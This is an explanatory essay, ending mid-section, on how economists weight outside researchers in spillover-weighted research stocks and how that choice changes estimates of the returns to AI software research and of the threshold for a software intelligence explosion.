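# Spillover-weighted research stocks and the counting of AI researchers

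## Why it matters which researchers are counted

In the economics of innovation, a spillover-weighted research stock measures the research an organisation's technology is based on. It adds the organisation's own research to the research of others, which gets less weight because an organisation can use only some of what outsiders discover. Economists have built such measures since the 1980s, often to study how firms benefit from each other's laboratories.

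The same tools are relevant to the newer question of how fast artificial intelligence could improve itself once AI systems do the work of AI researchers. Several groups are trying to answer it by comparing how quickly AI software has improved with how quickly the human effort behind it has grown. To measure that effort, they need a research input series, which is a yearly measure such as staff, papers or spending, and they have to decide whose effort to include.

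Deciding which researchers to count is hard because a frontier lab's models use ideas from its own staff, rival labs, universities and open-source developers. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the best current level of capability. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give the example of residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a signal past some of a neural network's layers. Language models commonly use them, but the inspiration came largely from work on computer vision. Counting only language researchers would therefore leave out the people behind that idea, while counting every vision researcher would include many whose work never contributed to a language model.

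### The equation behind the estimates

Most of these estimates start from an idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of technical progress to research input and to the level of technology already reached. The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard form in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. For AI software it reads:

dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency. If this year's methods match last year's performance with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises. E is effective research input, the amount of useful research effort at that moment, and c is a constant that sets the scale.

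The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is lower, the rate less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how progress changes as the technology advances. When β is positive, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the one before, presumably because researchers found the easier ideas first.

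Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A = c · E^λ · A^(−β). Now suppose that efficiency has grown at a steady rate for some years. The left-hand side is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too, and E^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. In growth rates, λ · g_E = β · g_A, which rearranges to:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

This ratio, r, is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Growth rates are in log points per year, so a rate of 1.0 means multiplying by about 2.7 each year, and a rate of 0.69 means doubling each year.

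The formula is attractive because it needs only two averages. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of estimation methods, calls it the naive method and recommends it for back-of-the-envelope work. The method can mislead when growth is unsteady and λ is small. It also cannot estimate λ and β separately, since any pair with the same ratio fits steady growth equally well.

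### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

Suppose AI systems do all of the research and the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same hardware runs twice as many AI researchers. Research input is then proportional to efficiency, E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives g_A = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β). As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, falls if r is below 1, and stays constant if r is exactly 1.

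*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the accelerating case "self-sustaining acceleration" because it needs no growth in human labour, training compute or any other input from outside the loop. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls this case "foom" and the alternative "fizzle", terms it takes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

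Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy model that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling lasts 1.5 months, each later one lasts three-quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit within eight months. With λ at 1, the slowing case corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the accelerating one to about 1.7. In reality r must eventually fall, since physical limits cap what any fixed amount of hardware can do.

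The threshold of r = 1 depends on some strong assumptions, including that research consists only of thinking. AI researchers also run experiments, which use compute, and in this scenario compute is not growing. Ho and Whitfill estimate that a 1% increase in experimental compute raises research input by about two-thirds of 1%. If labour and compute combine in the commonly used Cobb-Douglas form, labour has only a third of the effect, and r would have to exceed 3 before progress accelerated.

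Another assumption is that E = kA. This holds when A measures the efficiency of running models, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that existing estimates for AI mostly use the efficiency of training them. More efficient training yields more capable systems rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability equals. Setting E = kA also assumes that AI replaces everyone whose effort is counted in E, including outsiders. If one lab automates its research and the universities do not, only part of E grows with A, so the feedback is weaker.

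Research today is only partly automated, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two further terms: how much AI capability rises with software efficiency, and how much research effort rises with AI capability. They roughly estimate r itself at about 1, based on software efficiency and research input both tripling each year, with labour measured by frontier-lab staff. An estimate this close to the threshold is sensitive to small changes in the denominator, the growth of research input.

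### Growth counts, size by itself does not

The estimate of r is sensitive to which researchers are counted. In an invented example, software efficiency grows at 1.0 a year. One analyst counts a narrow group of researchers, which grows at 0.8 a year, and reports an r of 1.25. For the same software, an analyst who counts a wider group growing at 0.4 a year reports an r of 2.5.

Both figures are above 1, but they imply quite different rates of acceleration. If λ is 1, β is 0.8 for the narrow count and 0.4 for the wide one. Each doubling of efficiency after full automation then takes 87% as long as the last on the narrow count and 66% as long on the wide one, if hardware is fixed and we ignore the need for experiments. Progress becomes ten times faster after about seventeen doublings on the narrow count and five or six on the wide one.

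None of this depends on how many people either analyst counted. Suppose the second analyst learns that the wide count missed half of the researchers in every year, and doubles every figure. The series still grows at 0.4 a year and r is still 2.5. The constant c shrinks to compensate, but r doesn't depend on c. Multiplying every year's count by ten or by a hundredth wouldn't change r either. So we can't infer anything about r just from the fact that machine learning researchers outside the frontier labs far outnumber those inside.

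What the outsiders can change is the growth of the total. That growth is an average of the growth rates of the two groups, in which each group weighs as much as its share of the headcount. If outsiders multiply at the same pace as lab staff, an analyst can add any number of them without moving r at all. If they multiply more slowly they pull the average down, and a larger group pulls harder. In the example, a total that grows at 0.4 could consist of lab staff who make up a fifth of the researchers and grow at 0.8, alongside outsiders who make up four-fifths and grow at 0.3. Were the outsiders only half of the total, it would grow at 0.55 and r would be about 1.8. (These are snapshots. The faster-growing group's share rises every year, so the growth of the total creeps upward and the assumption of steady growth holds only roughly.)

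There is reason to expect such a gap in AI. Erdil and colleagues observe that narrow input measures can grow far faster than broad ones in a young field, simply because they start from a lower base. They give the example of computer chess, where an analyst could reasonably count either the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. For AI, Ho and Whitfill think both researchers and compute have probably grown more slowly in academia than in the labs. If so, including academia in the count raises r.

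### Three ways to count

The simplest rule is to count only researchers at the labs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a panel of four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024. An advantage of this rule is that everyone counted plausibly works on the technology whose progress the analyst is measuring. But it attributes all of that progress to the labs' own growth, although part of it came from elsewhere. If outside research matters and has grown more slowly than lab staff, the labs-only rule overstates the growth of research input and understates r.

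The opposite rule is to count everyone equally, so that a doctoral student anywhere in machine learning adds as much to E as an engineer at a frontier lab. This includes all outside contributors, but Forethought guesses that there are perhaps hundreds of thousands of AI software researchers in the world, and holds that the vast majority are not trying to improve state-of-the-art capabilities. Ho and Whitfill add that methods from outside the major companies may be much less useful to those companies, since it is unclear whether the methods work at the scale of frontier models. Overcounting does not distort r if the number of irrelevant researchers grows at the same rate as the number of relevant ones. If it grows more slowly, the estimate of r is too high, and if it grows faster, as in a boom in loosely related work, the estimate is too low. Chan and colleagues make the same point about drawing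 the boundary of a field.

An intermediate rule, which innovation economists would recognise, counts outside researchers by weight. Let L be the number of researchers at the lab or labs under study and X the number who work elsewhere. The total is then E = L + wX, where the spillover weight w is the fraction at which each outside researcher counts. Setting w to 0 gives the labs-only rule, and setting it to 1 counts everyone equally, so an analyst who uses either rule has chosen a weight, usually an extreme one.

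Weighting is risky because w may be wrong, and an error in w does not cancel out as a uniform miscount would. It changes the mix of faster-growing and slower-growing groups of researchers in the total. A constant w can also mislead if the true value has changed over time. For example, if labs started publishing less, each would learn less from its rivals' staff, and a fixed w would overstate the growth of effective input.

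Erdil and colleagues are pessimistic about using the data to choose the weights, by trying different ones and keeping the one that best explains the path of A. They tested this kind of estimation on US productivity from 1948 to 2014, for which there are far better data than for AI. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that, for telling λ and β apart, the 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not even reject, at the usual level of significance, the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that the researchers they counted had no effect on productivity. A short series for AI software is therefore unlikely to show whether an outsider should count for a tenth of an insider or a half.

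Nicholas Bloom and colleagues met the same problem in their 2020 study of falling research productivity, which made the ratio of growth rates popular. They wanted to include the price of light among their cases, but electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped to lower that price. They dropped the case because they "simply did not know how to construct a research series" that covered all of these technologies. For AI, a more promising approach is to use evidence from outside the time series on how much organisations in other industries have gained from research they did not do themselves.

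### Ideas and bargains

Interpreting such evidence requires one more distinction, between two ways an organisation can gain from other people's research. A knowledge spillover is a gain in one organisation's research or productivity from ideas that another produced and for which it did not fully pay. For example, a lab might read a university paper on a better training method and adopt the method. A rent spillover is a gain from buying an improved input for less than its full value to the buyer. If a chip designer's research leads to a processor that does twice the work for a 50% higher price, a lab that buys it gains from that research but learns nothing about how to build AI.

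Only knowledge spillovers belong in wX. The benefit of the cheaper processor is already counted as additional compute, so an analyst who also included the chip designers among outside AI researchers would count it twice. Some cases have features of both kinds of spillover. For example, a free software library for training neural networks saves a lab the cost of writing its own, which resembles a rent spillover at a price of zero, but engineers who study its code may also pick up ideas that they use elsewhere.

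In studies of ordinary firms, it is difficult to separate the benefit of learning from other industries' research from the benefit of buying their improved products. Firms often buy from the industries whose research is also most useful to them, and price statistics tend to miss part of the improvement in what they buy. An estimate that infers spillovers from a firm's productivity can therefore include both benefits and overstate how much the firm learned.

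## How economists build a pool of outside research

Much of the evidence on how firms gain from each other's research rests on a framework from *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth* (Griliches, 1979). The economist Zvi Griliches assumed that a firm's output depends on its ordinary inputs, on knowledge from its own research, and on a pool of knowledge from research done elsewhere. For firm i, the equation reads:

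Y_i = c · Z_i^(1−γ) · S_i^γ · P_i^b

Y is output, Z is an index of ordinary inputs such as labour and machinery, S is the firm's own research stock, P is the outside pool, and c is again a constant that sets the scale. The exponent γ is the percentage by which output rises when S rises by 1%, and the spillover coefficient b is the percentage by which output rises when P rises by 1%.

For illustration, let γ and b both be 0.1. A firm that doubles its research stock while the other firms' stocks stay the same produces about 7% more. If every firm doubles its stock, each produces about 15% more, because the pool has doubled too. Griliches used this difference to explain how research can have a larger effect on a whole industry than on any one firm in it. Similarly, a frontier lab that doubles its staff should achieve less if universities and rival labs stay the same size than if they double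 too.

To use the equation, an economist has to add up research over time, to get S, and then across organisations, to get P.

### Adding up past research

A firm can use what it learned in earlier years as well as what it learns today. Economists usually calculate the stock by the perpetual inventory method, which they also use for buildings and machines:

S_t = (1 − δ) · S_(t−1) + R_t

R_t is the research done in year t, measured in money or researcher-years, and δ is the rate at which older research loses its value. Economists usually set δ at about 15% a year, so research loses half its value in a little over four years and keeps about a fifth after ten. *Determinants of Knowledge Flows and Their Effect on Innovation* (Peri, 2005), a study of patenting in European and North American regions, uses 10%, which leaves about a third after ten years.

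Griliches says a firm's research depreciates because better products and processes replace the old ones and because the firm's knowledge leaks to its competitors. Leaks hurt the firm that did the research but benefit whoever picks up the idea, so the same research should lose value more slowly in other firms' pools than in its owner's stock. Griliches expected this but had hardly any evidence on the size of the difference. In practice, economists tend to calculate one stock for each firm and use it both as the firm's own stock and in other firms' pools.

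Outside research probably also takes longer to have an effect. In his review of the evidence, *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, Griliches (1991) attributes the delay to secrecy, slow publication and the time it takes to turn a borrowed idea into a product. Most of the studies he reviewed did not account for this delay.

Neither depreciation nor delay affects estimates of r as long as research grows steadily. A stock built up under steady growth grows at the same rate as the yearly research added to it, whatever the depreciation rate δ is. If the number of outside researchers grows at a rate of 0.3 a year and their ideas take two years to reach a lab, the lab uses 55% as much outside research as it would without the delay, but that amount also grows at 0.3 a year.

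When growth changes, the stock lags behind the headcount. Suppose a field has had 100 researchers for decades and then hires another 100. The headcount doubles at once, but with 15% depreciation the stock is only 15% higher after one year and 56% higher after five. In the idea production function, A already includes the results of a lab's past research, so today's headcount is a reasonable measure of L. The case for using a stock is stronger for outside research, because a lab may take up an idea from a paper that is several years old.

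### Why the weights come first

The outside pool for organisation i adds up the research stocks of all the others, each multiplied by a spillover weight:

P_i = Σ w_ij · S_j, for all j other than i

In the weight w_ij, i is the borrower and j is the source. Griliches described this weight as "the effective fraction of knowledge in j borrowed by industry i" and supposed that it falls as the technological distance between them grows.

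Ideally, economists would estimate the weights from the data by entering each outside industry's research as a separate variable and seeing which ones raise productivity in industry i. Griliches rejected this because there were only about 20 years of data for each of about 20 industries, far too few to estimate 20 separate effects per industry. Erdil and colleagues faced a similar limit with US productivity. The alternative is to set the weights in advance, using other information about who learns from whom, and combine all the outside research into a single variable. Economists can then estimate one coefficient, b, but the estimate depends on whether they chose sensible weights.

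The simplest method is to pool everyone in an industry with equal weights and leave everyone else out. Agricultural economists similarly grouped research by crop and climate, giving every research station in a climatic region equal access to the others' work. This method assumes that ideas reach every member of the group equally well and stop at its border. It also makes the weight from j to i the same as the weight from i to j. Some later agricultural work also included research from neighbouring regions at a lower rate.

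Equal weights give all the firms in an industry practically the same pool, so comparing the firms can't show what the pool is worth. Equal weights also overstate how much of a large organisation's research is relevant to a small one. Griliches gives the example of a small computer firm, which probably benefits from some of IBM's research but much less than you would expect from IBM's total spending on computers, because the small firm works in a narrower niche than the official industry categories describe. Counting every machine learning researcher equally has the same defect.

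One could base the weights on the official industry classification, which assigns longer codes to narrower groups. Research from a firm with the same four-digit code would count most, research from one that shares only three digits would count less, and so on. But this works only within a broad industry. Griliches points out that one can't tell from the codes whether leather is closer to food or to textiles.

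### Measuring overlap between fields

In 1986 the economist Adam Jaffe proposed comparing firms by the fields in which they patent. For each firm, list the share of its patents that falls into each field, and call this list T_i. The weight is then the cosine of the angle between two firms' lists:

w_ij = (T_i · T_j) / (|T_i| · |T_j|)

The numerator multiplies the two firms' shares in each field and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists of shares, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. The cosine is 1 if two firms divide their patents among fields in the same proportions and 0 if they have no field in common. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, apply this formula to nearly 2,000 US firms and 426 patent classes. They also build a second pool from the industries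 in which the firms sell, because a rival's research can take away a firm's customers even while it gives the firm ideas.

Jaffe's measure of technological proximity assumes that organisations learn most from others who work on the same things. *The Empirical Performance of a New Interindustry Technology Spillover Measure* (Los, 1997) illustrates this with findings about airflow around aircraft wings, which might help a truck manufacturer reduce drag but are of no use to a maker of wooden furniture.

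The measure is easy to apply to AI research. Suppose a frontier lab devotes 60% of its research to pretraining (the initial training of a model on large amounts of data), 40% to reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards), and none to computer vision. Its list is (0.6, 0.4, 0). University group B has 1,000 researchers and the list (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and university group D has 500 researchers and the list (0.5, 0.1, 0.4).

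For the lab and B, the products add up to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.20. The lengths of the two lists are 0.72 and 0.66, so the cosine is about 0.42. For the lab and D, the products add up to 0.34 and the cosine is about 0.73. B therefore contributes 418 researchers to the lab's pool and D contributes 364, for a total of 782. For simplicity, these figures use current headcounts instead of stocks. D has half as many researchers as B but contributes almost as much because more of its work is on pretraining.

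Swapping i and j in the formula changes nothing, so the weight from B to the lab equals the weight from the lab to B. The amount each adds to the other's pool can still differ because the organisations differ in size. If the lab has 200 researchers, B's pool gains 84 from the lab, while the lab's pool gains 418 from B. But the measure can't account for one of them being a better source of ideas than the other.

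This is a serious limitation in a field where some organisations publish nearly everything and others very little. Suppose a rival lab has 300 researchers, divides its effort exactly as the first lab does, and publishes nothing. Its cosine with the first lab is 1, so it adds 300 to the pool, nearly as much as D. B and D would still add their 782 if they stopped publishing, because the cosine depends only on what people work on. Patent data partly avoid this problem, since a firm has to disclose an invention to patent it, but data on how labs divide their staff among projects do not avoid it at all.

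An analyst could multiply each cosine by the share of results that the source lets out. The weights would then differ by direction, but the analyst would have to estimate that share. Griliches listed how much research is "spillable" among the field's main unsolved problems.

### How the categories change the answer

The cosine also depends on where the analyst draws the lines between fields. In the example, one could merge pretraining and reinforcement learning into a single field of language models. One could instead split pretraining into architecture, the design of the network, and data. Suppose the lab's 0.6 for pretraining consists of 0.1 for architecture and 0.5 for data. B's 0.2 is all architecture, and D's 0.5 is 0.4 architecture and 0.1 data. The same 1,500 researchers then produce these pools:

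| Fields | Weight on B | Weight on D | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 1 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Language models, vision | 0.55 | 0.83 | 971 |
| Pretraining, reinforcement learning, vision | 0.42 | 0.73 | 782 |
| Architecture, data, reinforcement learning, vision | 0.23 | 0.34 | 405 |

The choice of fields can move the count between two extremes. If there is only one field, every cosine is one and everyone counts equally. If the fields are so narrow that no two organisations share one, every cosine is zero and only the lab's own staff count.

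The number of fields has much less effect on the growth of the pool. If B grows at 0.2 a year and D at 0.5, the pool grows at 0.33 or 0.34 in each of the last three rows. The number of fields matters more when the analyst adds the pool directly to the lab's own staff. If the lab has 200 researchers and grows at 0.8, the total grows at 0.41 with two fields and at 0.48 with four. For software that improves at 1.0 a year, the estimate of r falls from 2.4 to 2.1 just because the analyst divided research on language models into three fields.

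### Letting fields be related

Jaffe's cosine treats any two different fields as equally unrelated. Research on aircraft wings would get zero weight for a truck manufacturer that held no aircraft patents, although this is the kind of borrowing Los had in mind. Similarly, residual connections came into language models largely from computer vision, but the vision researchers behind them would be left out of the outside research pool for a lab that did no vision research.

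Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen introduced a version in 2013 that removes this restriction. They named it after the Mahalanobis distance, a statistical measure of distance that allows for correlation between variables. It inserts a table, Ω, into the top line of the formula:

w_ij = (T_i · Ω · T_j) / (|T_i| · |T_j|)

Each entry of Ω measures how closely two fields are related. Each field's entry with itself is 1, and if all the other entries are 0, the formula reduces to Jaffe's. Economists calculate the entries from how often the same firm patents in both fields. Lucking and colleagues give the example of computer processing and computer input and output devices, which often occur together in one firm, so the measure treats them as close.

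Suppose pretraining and vision have a relatedness of 0.4 in the three-field example, and the other pairs are unrelated. The weight on B then rises from 0.42 to 0.72, the weight on D from 0.73 to 0.93, and the pool from 782 to 1,186. B gains more because most of its work is on vision. The method also reduces the damage from splitting a field arbitrarily, since the two halves would probably show up as closely related.

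Ω rests on the assumption that organisations combine fields that inform each other. Often they do, but a company may also work in two fields because the same customers buy both products. The weights are also the same in both directions, so language researchers would be counted as having as much influence on vision as vision researchers have on language, even if most of the ideas had gone one way.

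### Following purchases and citations

If the weights are to differ by direction, they have to come from something that itself has a direction. International trade is an obvious candidate, and Coe and Helpman (1993), in *International R&D Spillovers*, used it in a study of 22 countries. They gave each country a pool of foreign research, weighted by where its imports came from:

w_ij = m_ij / m_i

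Here m_ij is what country i imports from country j, and m_i is country i's total imports from all trade partners in the sample. If a small country buys half its imports from a large neighbour, the neighbour's research has a weight of 0.5 in the small country's pool. If the neighbour buys only 1% of its imports from the small country, the weight in the other direction is 0.01. The weights for each country add up to 1, so the pool is a weighted average of the partners' research stocks and does not grow just because a country trades more.

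Economists who weight foreign research by import shares assume that ideas travel with goods, or at least along the same routes. This is plausible when a country learns about a machine by importing it. But when economists replaced the actual import shares with random ones, the weighted research was often correlated with productivity just as strongly or more so. A good fit is therefore not much evidence that the ideas came with the imports.

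Studies of industries have used similar weights, often based on the share of industry j's output that industry i buys. Los classes these with the measures that mainly pick up rent spillovers. For an AI lab, such weights would include chip designers, whose contribution is already in the compute figures, and leave out researchers who publish papers, because they sell the lab nothing. Griliches saw the same problem with makers of photographic equipment and makers of scientific instruments. They may buy little from each other but learn a lot from each other's research because they work on similar problems.

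Los used purchase data differently, to compare what two industries buy. The method applies Jaffe's cosine to their lists of inputs, on the theory that industries with similar inputs have similar technologies and look for similar improvements. It can estimate closeness when there are no good patent data, but it makes the weights symmetric again.

Citations come closer to recording how ideas move. If patents in one region often cite patents from another, inventors in the citing region presumably know about work done in the cited one. Peri used 1.5 million patents and 4.5 million citations to estimate weights for 147 regions. Peri first counted the citations from each region to each other region, then ran a regression that removed differences in how many patents a region produces and how freely its inventors cite, and related what was left to borders, language, distance and technology. From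 this Peri calculated w_ij, the share of region j's research results that region i learns. A region's own research has a weight of 1, so the outside weights are fractions of that.

Peri found that, on average, about 21% of knowledge leaves its region of origin and about 12% leaves the country. Field matters even more than borders, as two regions with no specialities in common exchange only 5% as much knowledge as two with identical ones. Knowledge also flows more readily from regions that spend more on research per worker to regions that spend less. The estimates imply that if one region spends twice as much per worker as another, its results reach the other about 2.8 times as readily as the other's results reach it, all else being equal.

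It is disputed whether a citation shows that anyone learned anything, and citation weights have a simpler problem when applied to frontier labs. They do reflect secrecy at the source, since nobody can cite a paper that a lab never published. But a lab that publishes nothing also leaves no reference lists, so it appears to learn nothing from anyone, even if its staff read new papers every day. The borrower in E = L + wX is a frontier lab, so the missing reference lists are the ones most needed to estimate w.

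### What a weighted outsider is worth

These weights measure how much outside researchers should count relative to one another, not how many of them equal one of the lab's own. A cosine of 0.73 for D and 0.42 for B means that a researcher in D should count about 1.7 times as much as one in B, but not that a researcher in D is worth 73% of a lab employee. The Mahalanobis weights clearly can't be read as shares, because they can exceed 1. With the relatedness of 0.4 from the example, B's weight on a group exactly like itself would be about 1.2.

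The missing information is in the coefficients of Griliches's equation. One more unit of the firm's own research raises output by γ · Y / S_i, and one more unit in the pool raises it by b · Y / P_i. Dividing the second by the first gives the value of a weighted outsider, measured in the firm's own researchers:

(b / γ) · (S_i / P_i)

The value of an actual researcher in group j is this value times w_ij. If b equals γ and the lab has 200 researchers, a weighted outsider in the three-field pool of 782 is worth 200/782, or about 0.26, of an insider. A researcher in D is then worth 0.73 × 0.26, or about 0.19, and one in B about 0.11. If b were half as large as γ, these values would halve.

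Calculated this way, the result depends much less on the categories. With four fields the weight on D falls from 0.73 to 0.34, but the pool shrinks as well, and a researcher in D comes out at 0.17 of an insider. With two fields the figure is also 0.17, and in both cases a researcher in B is still worth about 0.11. Multiplying every weight by ten would change nothing at all, because the pool would be ten times as large and each weighted outsider worth a tenth as much. (This holds b and γ fixed. In practice an economist would estimate them afresh for each pool, and they would change somewhat.)

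An analyst who wants a value of w for E = L + wX should therefore combine the relative weights with an estimate of b/γ and the sizes of the lab and the pool; a cosine alone is not enough. The value also changes over time. If the lab's research grows at 0.8 a year and the pool at 0.34, S_i/P_i rises by almost 60% a year, and so does the number of insiders that one outsider is worth. This is because a 1% increase in the pool always has the same effect in the equation, while 1% of the pool becomes a smaller number of people relative to the lab.

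Over a longer period, it is therefore more consistent to combine the growth rates, weighting the lab's by γ and the pool's by b. If γ and b are equal, research input in the example grows at 0.57 a year. The sum L + wX, with w held constant, gives a different path, which agrees with this one only around the date for which the analyst calculated w.

Estimates of b come from ordinary firms, regions and countries. They are usually positive but vary a good deal with the method. The equation gives every organisation the same b, so a 1% larger pool raises output by the same percentage at a firm with a thousand researchers as at a firm with two, even if those two researchers have no time to read outside research.

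## Models in which outside ideas need inside researchers

A firm whose two researchers have no time to read will gain little from a larger pool of outside research. To allow for this, Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, proposed that a firm's research both generates new ideas and improves the firm's ability to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. They called this ability absorptive capacity. If they are right, the value of outside researchers to a frontier lab depends partly on the lab's own staff.

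### What a firm needs in order to learn

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They think it depends mainly on prior related knowledge, which ranges from basic skills and a shared vocabulary to familiarity with the latest results in a field. Part of their evidence is a psychology experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students with no earlier programming language, partly because they understood more of the concepts.

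Knowledge of this kind is cumulative. A firm that already works in a field can learn about the next development with less effort and can better judge which developments will matter. A firm that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may not notice when the field becomes important, and by the time it notices, catching up takes more effort. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. They suggest that it sometimes explains the "not invented here" attitude, since a firm's staff may dismiss an outside idea because they know too little to appreciate it.

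Some firms rely on gatekeepers, who monitor outside research and translate it into terms their colleagues understand, so not every employee has to follow it. But the colleagues still need enough background to use what they hear. When a field changes quickly and unpredictably, a gatekeeper may not know who in the firm could use a new result, so Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly broad range of staff to outside work.

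They also see a trade-off between shared and diverse expertise. Researchers who share a specialised vocabulary work together easily but can lose touch with everyone else. Researchers with varied backgrounds are more likely to know something related to a new idea. For example, a language lab that employed a few vision researchers would have been more likely to notice that residual connections were useful.

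A firm can't gain absorptive capacity just by hiring experts, because they also need time to learn how the firm works and what its problems are. So absorptive capacity probably depends more on the research a firm has done over several years than on this year's headcount. If a lab doubles its staff in a year, its ability to use outside ideas is likely to rise by less at first.

### The 1989 equation

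Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, restate the 1989 model in a compact form:

U = γ(L, d) · X

E = L + b · U

X is the research that outsiders do and U is the part of it that the firm can use. Here γ is not the exponent from Griliches's equation but absorptive capacity itself, a fraction between 0 and 1. It rises with the firm's own research, L, and falls with the difficulty of absorption, d. The coefficient b is the value of one unit of usable outside research, measured in units of the firm's own research. (In Griliches's equation, b was a percentage effect.)

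Suppose a lab has 200 researchers, there are 800 researchers outside it, and γ is 0.25. The lab can then use the equivalent of 200 outside researchers. If b is 1, they double its effective research from 200 to 400.

Outside knowledge is harder to absorb if it is complex, if nobody has written it down clearly, or if the people who produced it had other problems in mind, as university researchers often do. Rapid discovery also makes absorption harder because a firm needs more staff to keep up. Cohen and Levinthal expect that in a more difficult field, a firm with a given amount of research can use less of what outsiders do, but each addition to its own research increases the amount it can use by more. If anyone can use outside knowledge without special expertise, γ is 1 and the firm's own research has no effect on it.

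### When spillovers encourage research

Economists had usually expected spillovers to discourage research. If competitors can use a firm's discoveries without paying for them, each firm has a reason to spend less on research and rely on what the others discover. Cohen and Levinthal argued that spillovers also give a firm a reason to spend more, because it needs its own researchers to make use of its competitors' discoveries.

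We can see which effect is stronger in a simplified version with two competitors of equal size. One more unit of research gives the firm 1 unit directly. It also gives the firm b · γ_L · X through better absorption, where γ_L is the increase in γ per unit of own research. And it gives the competitor b · γ. If each unit that the competitor gains costs the firm the equivalent of h units, the net benefit is:

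1 + b · γ_L · X − h · b · γ

A higher b increases this benefit if γ_L · X is larger than h · γ. Since the firms are the same size, X equals L, and the condition reduces to ε > h. ε is the elasticity of absorptive capacity, the percentage by which γ rises when the firm's own research rises by 1%. Spillovers therefore encourage research if a firm's own research matters a lot for learning and its competitors' gains do it little harm. Cohen and Levinthal reached much the same conclusion.

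Cohen and Levinthal looked for the effect in data on 1,719 business units of US firms in the mid-1970s, using research managers' ratings of how well patents, secrecy and other methods protected innovations. In two of the four industries they examined separately, chemicals and electrical equipment, businesses spent a larger share of their sales on research where protection was weaker. They do not regard this as a direct test of their model, and the result concerns how much firms spend on research, not how much they learn.

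Other theorists have reached different conclusions. The condition ε > h holds the competitor's research fixed, but Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, lets both firms react. When one firm gets better at learning, the other has a reason to cut its research, which leaves less to learn from. In Grünfeld's model, absorptive capacity raises research spending only if the market is small or the learning effect is weak. Bae (2016), in *R&D Spillovers with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity*, lets firms divide their research between original work and work that helps them follow a competitor. As spillovers grow, firms shift from original work to following, and their total research falls.

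Both of these models describe firms that compete for the same customers. *The Need for Absorptive Capacity Alleviates the Free-Rider Problem in Knowledge Production* (Denrell, Luukkonen and colleagues, 2026) instead models people who share knowledge without competing, as academics often do. Each person divides their time between producing knowledge and learning from others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full-time production earns 1, and full-time learning would earn 4 if everybody else produced full time. If learning requires no preparation, people spend only a quarter of their time producing and earn 1 each, no more than if they had all worked alone. Now suppose that the return to learning is also proportional to the share of time a person spends producing. In the paper's equilibrium, people then spend 68% of their time producing and earn 1.27, because anyone who produced nothing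 would gain nothing from learning.

So whether spillovers encourage research seems to depend largely on how closely the organisations compete. Aghion and Jaravel (2015) note in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that even where spillovers do encourage research, firms do more only relative to a world without spillovers, and a gap remains between how much they do and how much would be best for society.

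The main consequence for counting researchers is that L and X may not be independent. If labs hire partly because there is more outside research to exploit, then outside research causes some of their staff growth, and the two contributions are even harder to separate statistically.

### What one more researcher adds

Dermot Leahy and Peter Neary asked whether governments should encourage firms to do research jointly, and they wanted an answer that did not depend on a particular equation for absorption. In their model, U can depend on L, X and d in any way that meets some mild conditions. The firm can use all outside research when d is 0 and none when d is 1. In between, U rises with both L and X but stays below X.

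Write U_L for the increase in U when the firm adds one unit of its own research, and U_X for the increase when outsiders add one unit of theirs. Since E = L + b · U, an extra insider raises effective research by 1 + b · U_L, and an extra outsider raises it by b · U_X. Dividing the outsider's contribution by the insider's gives what Leahy and Neary call the effective spillover coefficient:

b · U_X / (1 + b · U_L)

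This coefficient is the number of insiders that one more outsider is worth. If the firm could use all outside research without insiders' help, U_X would be 1 and U_L would be 0, and the coefficient would equal b. When the firm does need their help, it can use only part of what an extra outsider produces, so the numerator shrinks. The denominator grows because an extra insider makes discoveries and also helps the firm use other people's. The need for absorption therefore makes the firm's own research more valuable, and outside research less valuable, than their direct effects alone suggest.

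To calculate the coefficient we need a specific equation for U. A convenient one comes from an early, unpublished version of Kamien and Zang (2000), *Meet me halfway*:

U = (1 − d) · L^d · X^(1−d)

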